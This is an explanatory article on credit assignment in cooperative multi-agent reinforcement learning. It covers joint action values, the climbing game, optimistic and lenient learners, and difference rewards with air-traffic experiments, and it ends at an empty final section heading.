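# Joint action values and counterfactual baselines for credit assignment in multi-agent reinforcement learning

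## Why a shared reward does not show who contributed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an *agent*, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an *environment*, receives a number called a *reward*, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total future reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment and affect what happens to one another. If the agents form a team, designers often give them all the same reward. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, list the coordination of self-driving vehicles and the routing of network packets among the problems that fit this form. The designers then don't have to decide in advance what each agent's contribution is worth, but the agents have to work it out themselves.

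The *state*, s, is the full condition of the environment at one moment, such as the position of every robot and shelf in a warehouse. An *observation* is the part of the state that one agent can detect. A single observation may leave out a lot, so agents often work from a *history* of their own past observations and actions. An *action* is one agent's choice at one step, and a *policy* is its rule for choosing, usually a probability for each available action. In most of these problems, all agents choose at the same moment. Their choices form the *joint action*, u = (u₁, …, uₙ) for n agents. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a reward r(s, u), both of which depend on the whole joint action. With a *shared reward*, every agent receives that same number.

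What agents try to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards:

R = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

### Credit across agents and credit across time

Credit assignment means working out which actions produced a result, which is hard even for a single agent. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, illustrate this with chess, where the only reward comes at the end of the game and the final move rarely deserves all of it. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, call this the temporal problem. They distinguish it from the structural problem of assigning credit to the right component of a system, such as the right agent. Joint action values and counterfactual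 baselines address how to divide credit among agents. A team with a shared reward faces both problems, and Saleh Abadi and Soh rate cooperative tasks as the hardest setting for credit assignment because the two become entangled. Teams of language models also face both problems, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for such models.

Maisonhaute and colleagues give a small example of credit being divided wrongly among agents. Two agents search a grid for resources, and each resource they collect adds 1 to the shared reward. Agent A sees a resource and mistakenly walks away from it, while agent B collects one elsewhere in the same step. Both agents receive +1, so A becomes more likely to walk away next time. This is *over-crediting*, in which learning reinforces one agent's action because a teammate did well. Learning can also discourage a good action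 because a teammate made a mistake in the same step.

Averaging over many trials partly solves this problem. If teammate B collects resources at the same rate whatever agent A does, B raises the average reward after each of A's actions equally, so with enough trials A's better action will still have the higher average. This can take a lot of trials. If nine teammates each independently collect a resource on half of all steps, their combined total per step has a standard deviation of 1.5, more than the single point that A can add or withhold. Foerster and colleagues note that teammates' exploration makes each agent's learning signal very noisy, particularly in large teams. Averaging also assumes that B's rate stays constant, but it will change while B is learning.

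Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by writing a separate reward for each agent. Foerster and colleagues object that such rewards are not generally available in cooperative tasks and often fail to encourage an agent to make a sacrifice for the team.

### How agents learn from rewards

One family of methods learns values and derives behaviour from them. An *action value*, Q(s, a), is the return an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, keeps a table of such values and corrects one entry after every step:

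Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The reward just received plus the best value available from the next state is a slightly better-informed estimate than the old entry, so the update moves the entry part of the way towards it. The agent usually picks the *greedy* action, the one with the highest value, but occasionally picks at random to explore. For a single agent that sees the whole state, the table converges to the correct values under mild conditions. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026), it is an open question which assumptions would ensure convergence when several agents learn this way at the same time.

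Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Write π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s, and J for the expected return. Leaving aside details of discounting, the simplest version changes the policy's parameters in the direction

∇J = E( R ∇ log π(a | s) )

where E stands for the average over the steps that the agent experiences. The factor ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely, and multiplying it by the return R pushes harder towards actions that high returns followed.

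Returns vary a good deal from one attempt to the next, so it is common to subtract a *baseline* b(s), often an estimate of the usual return from that state:

∇J = E( (R − b(s)) ∇ log π(a | s) )

An action now gains probability only if it turned out better than usual. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise without changing the average update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action being evaluated. Because the action probabilities sum to one, the baseline's effects on the different actions then cancel on average. In a team, one agent's baseline may therefore depend on what all the *other* agents just did, but an ordinary b(s) depends only on the state. It removes what teammates usually contribute in that state, while a teammate's lucky find in this step still increases the credit every agent receives.

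A *critic* is a learned value estimate that helps to train a policy, which then goes by the name of *actor*. A common critic learns V(s), the expected return from state s, and replaces R − b(s) with

δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

This quantity is positive when a step went better than the critic predicted. The actor can therefore learn after each step, whereas the plain policy gradient can only be computed once the episode ends. After training, the actor runs without the critic.

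### Two kinds of action value

In a team, "the value of an action" can refer to the team's joint action or to one agent's action. The *joint action value* Q(s, u) is the expected return after the team takes joint action u in state s and every agent follows its policy from then on. The *single-agent action value* Qᵢ(s, uᵢ) is the expected return after agent i takes action uᵢ in state s, averaged over the other agents' actions. An *independent learner* uses the single-agent action value, because it learns only from its own observations, actions and reward, and treats its teammates as part of the environment.

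A simple identity links the two. Let u₋ᵢ stand for the actions of everyone except agent i, and π₋ᵢ(u₋ᵢ | s) for the probability that the others choose them. When all policies are fixed and every agent sees the state,

Qᵢ(s, uᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(u₋ᵢ | s) Q(s, uᵢ, u₋ᵢ)

with the sum running over every combination of the other agents' actions. For agents with only partial observations, the average also runs over the histories that the others might have seen. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for histories of limited length, and Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a version for full histories. The identity holds between exact values. Carrying it over to trained critics requires critics that have converged, an assumption that both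 papers concede is unrealistic.

A single-agent value is the correct expected return for agent i's action given the team's current behavior, but it doesn't show how the return varies with the other agents' actions. Two actions can have the same average even though one gives a steady return and the other gives an excellent or disastrous return depending on what the other agents do. The climbing game of 1998 is the classic numerical example. The joint value distinguishes these cases. In the 2021 paper's terms, a joint value is, from agent i's perspective, one sample from the distribution of returns that may follow its action, and the single-agent value is the mean of that distribution.

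### The average moves as teammates learn

The weights in the identity are the teammates' policies, which change as the teammates learn. Qᵢ(s, uᵢ) therefore changes too, even if the environment and agent i's own policy stay fixed. This is called *non-stationarity*. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors, which is competitive rather than cooperative but shows the same effect. Paper is the best reply to an opponent who always plays rock, but it stops being the best reply once the opponent adapts, even though the game itself has not changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats non-stationarity as the fundamental difference between learning alone and learning among others, since it invalidates the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent algorithms.

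According to Amato, an agent i using independent Q-learning averages over its teammates' actions and histories, weighted by how often they occurred when agent i made its choice during training. The average therefore includes the teammates' random exploration and policies they have since abandoned. If the teammates stopped learning, agent i would face an ordinary single-agent problem. Because they keep learning, the method may never converge, though Amato adds that it can perform well in practice.

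Joint action values avoid only part of this problem. The value of a given joint action u holds the teammates' present actions fixed, so in a single-step game it does not depend on how often the teammates choose those actions. In a longer task, the return also includes later steps, on which every agent follows its current policy, so the joint value changes if those policies change.

### What a value takes as input, and what it is for

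Learning joint action values requires access to the other agents' actions. That is easy in a simulator and often impossible once the agents are at work. *Centralised training with decentralised execution* is the usual compromise: the training algorithm may use information from the whole team, but each finished policy runs on its own agent's history alone. With h for the histories of all agents and hᵢ for that of agent i, the policy gradient for agent i becomes

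∇J = E( Q(h, u) ∇ log πᵢ(uᵢ | hᵢ) )

The critic Q evaluates what the whole team did, while agent i's policy needs only that agent's history, so the critic can be discarded after training. Amato notes that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined this kind of training, and he takes it to cover any information or coordination during learning that is unavailable during execution. He also warns that the critic estimates the value of the agents' actual separate policies, not that of a central controller that could direct them all.

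It would be easy to conclude from all this that Q-learning goes with single-agent values and critics go with joint ones. But what a value takes as input is one choice, and how an algorithm uses that value is another. Claus and Boutilier, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, already studied Q-learning both for agents that ignore their teammates and for agents that learn the value of joint actions. The joint version needs no new idea, only u in place of a:

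Q(s, u) ← Q(s, u) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, u′) − Q(s, u) )

COMA, from Foerster and colleagues, trains policies with a critic that is a Q-function of the joint action. MADDPG, from the same year, gives each agent its own joint-action critic.

| The value takes as input | Used to pick the greedy action | Used as a critic |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own action | Independent Q-learning | Independent actor-critic |
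| The joint action | Q-learning on joint actions | COMA, MADDPG |

When every agent sees the full state, joint Q-learning can run without a central controller. Each agent looks up the best joint action and carries out its own part, which works if they all break ties the same way. Agents with private observations cannot do this lookup because they do not know which state they are in, so a joint value is more useful to them as a critic.

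The term "centralised critic" covers both *joint-action critics*, which take every agent's action as input, and critics that see only the global state and estimate V(s). The second kind is also centralised, but it produces only one δ per step, which all agents share. Foerster and colleagues point out that an update based on this shared δ does not address how a particular agent's action contributed to the team's reward.

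### The size of the joint table

Five agents with ten actions each have 10⁵, or 100,000, joint actions. A joint table needs that many entries for every state, while five separate tables need 50 in total. With ten agents, the joint table needs ten billion entries per state. Each joint entry also gets less data. If all five agents choose at random, a particular joint action comes up about once in 100,000 visits to a state, while a particular action of one agent comes up once in ten. The single-agent entry averages over the other agents' actions, but it is based on far more data.

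Amato describes two ways for a team to find its best joint action without checking every combination. A coordination graph assumes that the team's value is a sum of parts that each involve only a few agents, which limits the values it can represent. The alternative is to let the agents choose in sequence, each knowing the earlier choices. The number of options to check is then the sum of the agents' action counts instead of their product. For five agents with ten actions each, that is 50 options instead of 100,000. However, choosing in sequence requires central control or communication while the agents act.

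A critic only has to evaluate the joint action that the team took and, for a counterfactual baseline, a few alternatives to it, rather than find the best joint action. Foerster and colleagues observe that a neural network with one output per joint action would still be impractical to train. COMA instead gives the network the other agents' actions as input, and the size of this input grows only linearly with the number of agents. The estimates for joint actions that the team has never tried then depend on how well the network generalises from the ones it has tried.

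## The climbing game: independent and joint-action learners

With two agents and three actions each, a joint table has only nine entries, and the agents can fill it in by trial and error. In 1998 Claus and Boutilier used games of this size to study whether agents that learn joint values coordinate better than independent learners. Their games have a single state, which the agents play over and over, so there is no next state to value and the Q-learning update shrinks to

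Q ← Q + α ( r − Q )

In the *climbing game*, agent 1 chooses a column while agent 2 chooses a row, and both receive the number in the cell where they meet:

| | Agent 1: left | Agent 1: middle | Agent 1: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: top** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: centre** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: bottom** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when agent 1 plays left and agent 2 plays top. But if agent 2 happens to play centre instead, both lose 30.

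If agent 2 picks its row at random, roughly as learners do early on, left is worth (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, to agent 1, while middle is worth about −7.7 and right about 3.7. An independent learner keeps only these three averages, so it moves to the right column and away from the one that contains the 11. Agent 2's rows average about −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so it moves towards the bottom row. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call this *relative overgeneralisation*, in which agents settle for a worse outcome because the actions that lead to it do better against arbitrary partners.

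Comparing results across papers requires knowing which agent chooses the row. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012), agent 1 does, so the paper's averages for agent 1 are the second set. The game is still in use. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues reran it with neural critics in 2021, and *QSIM* (2026), which proposes a remedy for overestimated values, includes a rearranged version among its tests.

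### From a joint table to a choice of action

A *joint-action learner* has to see its partner's action. If the agents play left and top and receive 11, the learner moves the entry Q(left, top) towards 11 and leaves the other eight entries unchanged. It also counts how often its partner has chosen each row and treats those frequencies as the probabilities of the partner's next choice. Game theorists call this way of forming beliefs *fictitious play*.

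The table alone doesn't tell agent 1 which column to choose, because each column has three values. To get one value per column, the learner weights the joint values by its beliefs:

EV(a) = Σ P(b) Q(a, b)

Here a is the agent's own action, and the sum runs over the partner's actions b. With several partners, P(b) is the product of the agent's separate beliefs about each of them. The learner then chooses by *Boltzmann exploration*, picking each action with probability proportional to e^(EV(a)/T). At a high temperature T the choice is almost random. As T falls, the learner picks the action with the highest EV more often.

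Suppose agent 1 has learned all nine payoffs, and in ten rounds agent 2 has played top once, centre twice and bottom seven times. Left then has an expected value of 0.1 × 11 + 0.2 × (−30) + 0.7 × 0 = −4.9. The same calculation gives −1.6 for middle and 4.7 for right. Agent 1 picks right about 52% of the time at a temperature of 10, and almost always at a temperature of 1. Left and top together yield 11, but agent 1 estimates only a 10% chance that agent 2 will play top.

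This weighted sum is the identity that links joint and single-agent values, with observed frequencies in place of the partner's true policy. Against a random partner, the beliefs approach one third each, and the joint-action learner gets the same values as the independent learner: −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. If agent 1 thinks centre and bottom are equally likely, left is its best choice only when it assigns top a probability above about 65%. Agent 2 avoids top for much the same reason, so agent 1 rarely sees top played and has little reason to raise its estimate.

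Claus and Boutilier found only a modest advantage for joint-action learners even in an easier game, where either of two matching pairs of actions gives a reward of 10 and a mismatch gives 0. Over 100 trials, independent learners coordinated quickly, and joint-action learners did somewhat better after the same number of rounds. Claus and Boutilier attribute the difference mainly to the larger gap between the joint-action learners' values, which makes Boltzmann exploration slightly more likely to choose the better action.

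### Convergence, but not to the best outcome

For the climbing game, Claus and Boutilier plot 2,500 rounds of play with a starting temperature of 10,000. The agents first settle on the right column and bottom row, where the reward is 5. While agent 1 mostly stays in the right column, agent 2 finds through exploration that the middle row gives a reward of 6, and switches. Agent 1 can then get 7 by moving to the middle column, so it switches too, and they stay there.

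Middle and centre is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing only its own action. Left and top is another, worth four points more, but both agents would have to switch in the same round to reach it. If only one switches, the team's reward drops from 7 to −30.

Claus and Boutilier's convergence theorem covers both kinds of learner. The probability that the agents are playing an equilibrium approaches one under four conditions:

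- The learning rate falls over time, slowly enough that its sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite.
- Each agent tries each of its actions infinitely often.
- No action ever has zero probability.
- The chance of choosing an action other than the one with the highest estimated value falls to zero.

Their argument is informal. Away from equilibrium, one agent can improve the result by itself, and it will eventually discover this while its partner keeps playing the same action. Leaving an equilibrium generally takes many exploratory moves close together, which becomes less likely as exploration decreases.

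The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. This matters because, although the best joint policy is always an equilibrium when the reward is shared, other equilibria can be worse by any amount, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows with a simple proof. Claus and Boutilier also question how useful the guarantee is in complicated games, because it requires exploration to fade over time, which makes each shift towards a better joint action slower than the last.

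Joint-action learners are also delayed by how slowly their beliefs change. If agent 1 is playing right when agent 2 switches from bottom to centre, agent 1 will expect middle to beat right only once it puts the chance of centre above five sixths (ignoring top). If agent 2 had played bottom for 1,000 rounds before switching, agent 1 would need to see another 5,000 rounds of centre. Claus and Boutilier say that basing beliefs only on recent rounds helped considerably in early experiments, but they don't report the results.

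### Optimistic exploration

What can a joint-action learner do with its table that an independent learner can't? Claus and Boutilier's answer is to change how it explores. For each of its own actions, the agent looks up the best value in the table, assuming that its partner will play the matching action:

MaxQ(a) = max Q(a, b), taken over the partner's actions b

In the climbing game this gives 11 for left, 7 for middle and 6 for right, so left comes first. The authors tried three ways of using the number. *Optimistic Boltzmann* exploration puts MaxQ in place of the expected value. The *weighted* version multiplies MaxQ by the believed probability that the partner will make the matching choice. The *combined* version mixes optimism with the ordinary expected value, using a weight ρ between 0 and 1:

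C(a) = ρ MaxQ(a) + (1 − ρ) EV(a)

The optimistic strategies were also tested on a different game, the *penalty game*. Two matching pairs of actions give each agent a reward of 10, a safe matching pair gives 2, and both agents receive a penalty if they choose actions from different good pairs. Ordinary joint-action learners reached a 10 less often as the penalty grew, and with a penalty of 100 they were almost certain to end up with the safe 2. Plain optimism did badly because both 10s look equally attractive, and an agent that ignores its beliefs about its partner can't tell which one the partner will choose. Weighted optimism and the combined version both reached a 10 every time, and the combined version also collected more reward along the way.

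The paper describes these experiments as preliminary, and the right amount of optimism depends on the game. In the climbing game with even beliefs, the combined score ranks left above right for agent 1 only if ρ is above two thirds.

### Optimism without a joint table

Independent learners can be optimistic without joint values. An independent learner can't see which row its partner chose, but it can remember the best reward it has received from each of its own columns. When payoffs are fixed, those records are exactly the MaxQ values of 11, 7 and 6. Claus and Boutilier were therefore too pessimistic in thinking that the lack of joint values left little that could be done for independent learners.

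*An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Lauer and Riedmiller, 2000) builds *distributed Q-learning* on this idea. A new estimate replaces the old one only if it is higher. To stop agents from combining actions from two equally good outcomes, each agent keeps its current action until another action has a strictly higher value. According to Matignon and colleagues, the algorithm provably finds optimal policies in cooperative tasks with deterministic rewards and transitions, including tasks with many states.

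A less extreme method is *hysteretic Q-learning*, from Matignon and colleagues, in *Hysteretic Q-Learning* (2007). It lets bad results count, but only a little. The learner uses the rate α when a reward is at least as high as its current estimate and a smaller rate β when the reward is lower:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α ( r − Q(a) ) if r ≥ Q(a)

Q(a) ← Q(a) + β ( r − Q(a) ) if r < Q(a)

Take α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, with a partner that still plays at random. The value of left stops drifting when the upward pull of the 11 balances the downward pull of the −30 and the 0:

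0.1 (11 − Q) = 0.01 ( (Q + 30) + Q )

The solution for left is about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for middle and 5.4 for right, so left is now agent 1's best action even though its partner hasn't learned anything yet. By the same calculation, top is best for agent 2. Neither agent needs to see the other's choices. This is an advantage for robots, where Matignon and colleagues consider it hard to guarantee that each one can observe what all the others do.

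These values no longer accurately estimate the expected return, so Garrido-Merchán describes optimistic, hysteretic and lenient methods as ways to select an equilibrium rather than improvements in learning.

### Where random rewards mislead an optimist

Optimistic agents can mistake a lucky reward for a good action. *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Kapetanakis and Kudenko, 2002) studies this problem with two harder versions of the climbing game. In the partly random version, middle and centre gives a reward of either 14 or 0 with equal chance. The average is still 7, but an agent that remembers only its best reward will rank middle, at 14, above left, at 11. In the fully random version, every cell has two possible rewards that average to the original value.

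Kapetanakis and Kudenko's own method, the *frequency maximum Q-value* heuristic (FMQ), favours actions that yield their highest reward often. Wei and Luke compared it with the other independent learners over 10,000 runs per game, after tuning each method to each game. The table counts the runs that ended on the best joint action:

| Independent learner | Fixed rewards | Partly random | Fully random |
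|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 |
| FMQ | 9,956 | 9,857 | 3,894 |
| Lenient learning | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

With fixed rewards, independent learners solve the climbing game almost perfectly, so they don't need a joint table. With random rewards, their exact success rates depend on tuning. In Matignon and colleagues' 2012 survey, hysteretic learners succeeded in 82% of trials on the partly random game and in none on the fully random one.

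In the fully random game, hysteretic learning ranks agent 1's actions wrongly. Against a random partner, the left column yields 12, 10, 5, 5, −5 or −65, and the right column yields 12, 10, 8, 0, 0 or −8, all equally likely. With the same two learning rates as before, the estimated value of left settles at about 6.7 and that of right at about 9.2. No β above zero puts left ahead of right.

*A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games* identifies the difficulty as telling whether a poor reward came from miscoordination or from noise. Joint values do have an advantage here, because a joint-action learner records the 14s and 0s in the same cell, where they average 7, and the −30s in other cells. It can then assume that its partner will choose well without also assuming that noisy rewards will turn out high. An independent learner mixes all these rewards together under one action.

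*Lenient learning* avoids much of the problem by being optimistic only at first. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has its own temperature T, and a reward below the current estimate changes the estimate only with probability 1 − e^(−1/(θT)), where θ controls how long the lenience lasts. With θ = 1 and a starting temperature of 50, this probability is about 2%. Each use of an action multiplies its temperature by 0.995, so the probability rises to 63% after about 780 uses, and the learner eventually averages nearly all the rewards it receives.

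Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, tracked the agents' value estimates during a run of the fully random game. At first both agents overestimated their second action, valuing it at close to 14. Because they kept choosing it, its temperature fell, and the zero rewards began to lower its estimated value. The agents then went back to exploring. They had used the action that leads to the 11 less often, so its temperature was still high and its good rewards counted for more than its penalties, and both agents settled on it.

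Wei and Luke note that lenient learners converge more slowly than greedier methods, and that success in the climbing game drops quickly if the initial estimates are above 10, because the agents then ignore nearly every reward as too low. Lenient learning also doesn't always find the right policy. In another of their test games, where random transitions make the better route look worse, it did so in only 73% of runs, though that was still the best result of any method.

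More recent work tries to justify optimism more rigorously. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimism only in exploration, as Claus and Boutilier proposed, and favours actions with the highest achievable return. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) regard most of the earlier methods as heuristics and derive an optimistic value from the theory of risk, with a single parameter controlling how much good outcomes outweigh bad ones. On a task where two agents balance a ball on a table, their best setting scored 169.2, against 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for plain Q-learning. This gain, measured over ten runs, is small, and the derivation of their decentralised update assumes deterministic transitions.

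## Difference rewards: the team's result with and without one agent's action

Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learners all receive the shared reward and differ only in how they react to it. Another approach is to change the reward itself, so that each agent receives a number that reflects its own contribution. In 2001 Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, asked which individual rewards would lead a large group of learning programs to a good collective result. One of their answers is now known as the *difference reward*. It compares the team's reward with what the team would have received if agent i had taken a default action cᵢ:

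Dᵢ(s, u) = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

The other agents' actions are the same in both terms. The default action is often a null action, which amounts to taking the agent out of the team. Wolpert and Tumer called their version the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

### Alignment and noise

Suppose agent i switches to a different action while its teammates' actions stay the same. The second term of D contains the default action instead of i's, so it stays fixed, and D changes by exactly as much as the team reward. Wolpert and Tumer call a reward with this property *factored*. The team reward itself is also factored, as is any reward made by subtracting from it a term that agent i's action cannot affect, but these rewards differ in how noisy they are.

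In the earlier example, nine teammates each collect a resource on half of all steps. With "collect nothing" as the default, the teammates' resources appear in both terms of D and cancel, so the tenth agent receives 1 if it collected a resource and 0 if it didn't. In *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert define a reward's *learnability* as how strongly it responds to the agent's own action, divided by how strongly it responds to the other agents' actions. They write that difference rewards are more learnable than the shared reward in many circumstances, especially in large problems, and can speed up convergence by orders of magnitude.

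The cancellation is complete only when the team's reward is the sum of the agents' separate contributions, which isn't the case in the climbing game. With right as agent 1's default and a partner that plays at random, left has an average D of −10, middle about −11.3 and right 0. The order is the same as with the shared reward because D subtracts the same average from all three columns, so an independent learner still avoids left. Its rewards for left also become slightly noisier, with a standard deviation of 19.5 instead of 17.3. Difference rewards can help an agent learn the average value of its actions from fewer trials, but that doesn't help when the average is misleading.

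### When removing one agent changes nothing

A team of two drones earns 10 if at least one of them photographs a field. If both do, removing one drone's photograph would leave the reward at 10, so each drone gets a credit of 10 − 10 = 0, even though together they earned the whole reward. The wildfire simulator in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) produces the same result when two crews treat the same patch of ground in the same way.

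A difference reward of zero is correct for each drone because either could leave without reducing the team's reward if the other stayed. If there were a second field worth 4, a drone that moved there would get 14 − 10 = 4, which is a good reason to go. But D measures the effect of changing only one agent's action at a time. If both drones leave because their credit is zero, the team loses the 10.

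The same thing happens when a team has too few agents on a job. In a *tightly coupled* task, several agents have to act together to earn any reward. Zerbel and Tumer, in *The Power of Suggestion*, give the example of a table that takes at least three robots to move. A robot that starts lifting alone is doing the right thing, but the table doesn't move with or without it, so D is zero. The robots get a signal only if at least three of them happen to lift at the same time.

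Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, deal with missing partners by imagining them. Instead of removing agent i, their method adds n copies of it, all doing what it is doing, and divides the improvement by n:

D++ᵢ(n) = ( r(s, u with n copies of i added) − r(s, u) ) / n

Setting n to −1 gives the ordinary difference reward. The algorithm first checks whether adding enough copies to meet the task's requirement would give more credit than D. If not, it uses D. Otherwise it adds copies one at a time until the credit rises. Suppose moving the table is worth 12:

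| Robots lifting | Team reward | D for each lifter | D++ for each lifter | Credit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by n makes the credit grow as the team gets closer to having enough robots. The fourth robot brings everyone's credit back to zero, so D++ doesn't solve the problem of the two drones.

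D++ also gives up the guarantee of alignment, because its first term depends on agent i's own action. If a robot could do a small job worth 3 by itself, D would correctly give it 3 for that job. But D++ would give it 6 for lifting the table alone, so it will prefer to lift, and the team will get nothing until others join in. This trade-off is reasonable if partners eventually join.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++, which adds imagined copies of an agent when calculating its reward, against the ordinary difference reward, D, and the shared reward. Twelve simulated rovers explored an area with ten points of interest, each of which counted only when three rovers, or six in a harder version, observed it together. D++ outperformed both alternatives. Copies are less useful in mixed teams, where a job may need a partner with different abilities. In *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards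 for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, by Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, each rover learned which types of partner to imagine, which beat choosing types at random by more than 40%.

### Air traffic: one extra simulation per agent

Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, tested difference rewards on FACET, NASA's simulator of US air traffic. Making every aircraft an agent would have meant more than 40,000 agents a day, so the agents were instead *fixes*, the points on the map that flight plans pass through. Each agent set only the distance, in miles, that aircraft had to keep between them on the way to its fix. A larger distance slows traffic, which relieves congestion further along the route but causes delays behind the fix.

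The shared reward combined two penalties:

G = −( (1 − α) B + α C )

B counts aircraft still in a sector after a set time, weighted by how late they are. C grows exponentially as the number of aircraft in a sector exceeds its official capacity. The weight α was 0.5 in most tests. When it was 1, delays didn't count, and every method produced the same useless solution of blocking all air traffic.

The agents were simple independent learners. Each kept a table with one value per separation distance, updated it as in the climbing game, and tried a random distance a quarter of the time. The experiments differed in the reward the agents received. To calculate D, Tumer and Agogino treated the simulator as a black box. They ran it once with every agent's choice, then once more for each agent with that agent's choice replaced by the default. With 20 agents, this took 21 runs per learning step.

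They also tried two faster estimates of D that need no extra runs. Counting the aircraft in each sector is the slow part of the calculation, while turning those counts into penalties takes microseconds. Most aircraft are affected by only one agent, so each count is roughly the sum of the agents' separate contributions, and an agent can estimate its own share from past averages. Suppose a sector holds 30 aircraft now, has averaged 28 when the agent chose its current distance, and has averaged 25 overall. Without the effect of that choice, the agent would expect 30 − 28 + 25 = 27 aircraft. The estimated D is the penalty at 27 minus the penalty at 30, which is negative if the sector is over capacity. The other estimate replaces the overall average with the average count under the default action.

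The main comparison had 300 aircraft, 20 agents and two points of congestion. Scores are averages over 30 trials, and closer to zero is better:

| Method | Learning steps | Simulator runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, calculated in full | 2,100 | 44,100 | −219.9 |
| D, estimated from the overall average | 2,100 | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| D, estimated from the default's average | 2,100 | 2,100 | −234.4 |
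| D, calculated in full | 100 | 2,100 | −277.0 |
| Shared reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Best of many random policies | 2,100 | 2,100 | −639.0 |

With the same number of learning steps, the full difference reward (D) cut the penalty by 47% compared with the shared reward, but it used 21 times as many simulations. With the number of simulations held equal, 100 steps with D still gave a penalty a third lower than 2,100 steps with the shared reward. The estimates of D did even better with that many simulations, although early in learning, before the agents had gathered useful averages, they were no better than the shared reward. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same with 50 agents.

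Random search is a weak method to compare against, though Tumer and Agogino describe it as a current industry approach. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, they also let the agents delay departures and reroute aircraft, and individual rewards then reduced congestion by up to 80% compared with the shared reward.

The task suits difference rewards partly because each agent makes a choice and gets its result at the end of the same episode. In other tasks, an agent may contribute mainly by influencing what its teammates do. Gonzalez points out in *Influence Based Reward Shaping in Multiagent Systems* that existing methods of this type handle such indirect effects poorly. A scout that leads its teammates to a resource gets no credit for their finds if the calculation removes the scout but leaves its teammates where they are.

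### The aristocrat utility and its moving target

The estimate based on overall averages compares an agent's choice with what it usually does instead of with a fixed default. Wolpert and Tumer had already worked out an exact version of this idea, the *aristocrat utility*:

AUᵢ(s, u) = r(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(a | s) r(s, (u₋ᵢ, a))

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a, each weighted by the probability that the agent chooses it. The result is positive if the agent's action was better than its average action, given what the others did. Wolpert and Tumer show that, under fairly mild approximations, no other difference-type reward has a better signal-to-noise ratio.

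The reward now depends on the agent's own policy, which can make learning unstable. Suppose an agent has three actions that would give the team 10, 9 and 2, with its teammates' actions fixed. If it chooses among them equally often, its average is 7, and subtracting this average gives utilities of 3, 2 and −5. A value-based learner stores these utilities and starts to choose the first action nearly every time. Its average then rises towards 10, and the utility of the first action falls towards 0. The learner still has a stored value of 2 for the second action from the early trials, so it switches to that action, even though it is worse. The switch changes the average again. Wolpert and Tumer call this mutual dependence between policy and utility the *self-consistency problem*.

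They avoided it by going back to a default that does not depend on the agent's action probabilities. According to their theory, a default close to the agent's average action usually produces less noise than a null action. The default can even be an impossible action, such as one third of each of three options. COMA still averages over the agent's own policy, but it avoids the problem because it uses the average as a policy-gradient baseline, whose expected effect on the update is zero.

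### Simulation costs and the choice of default

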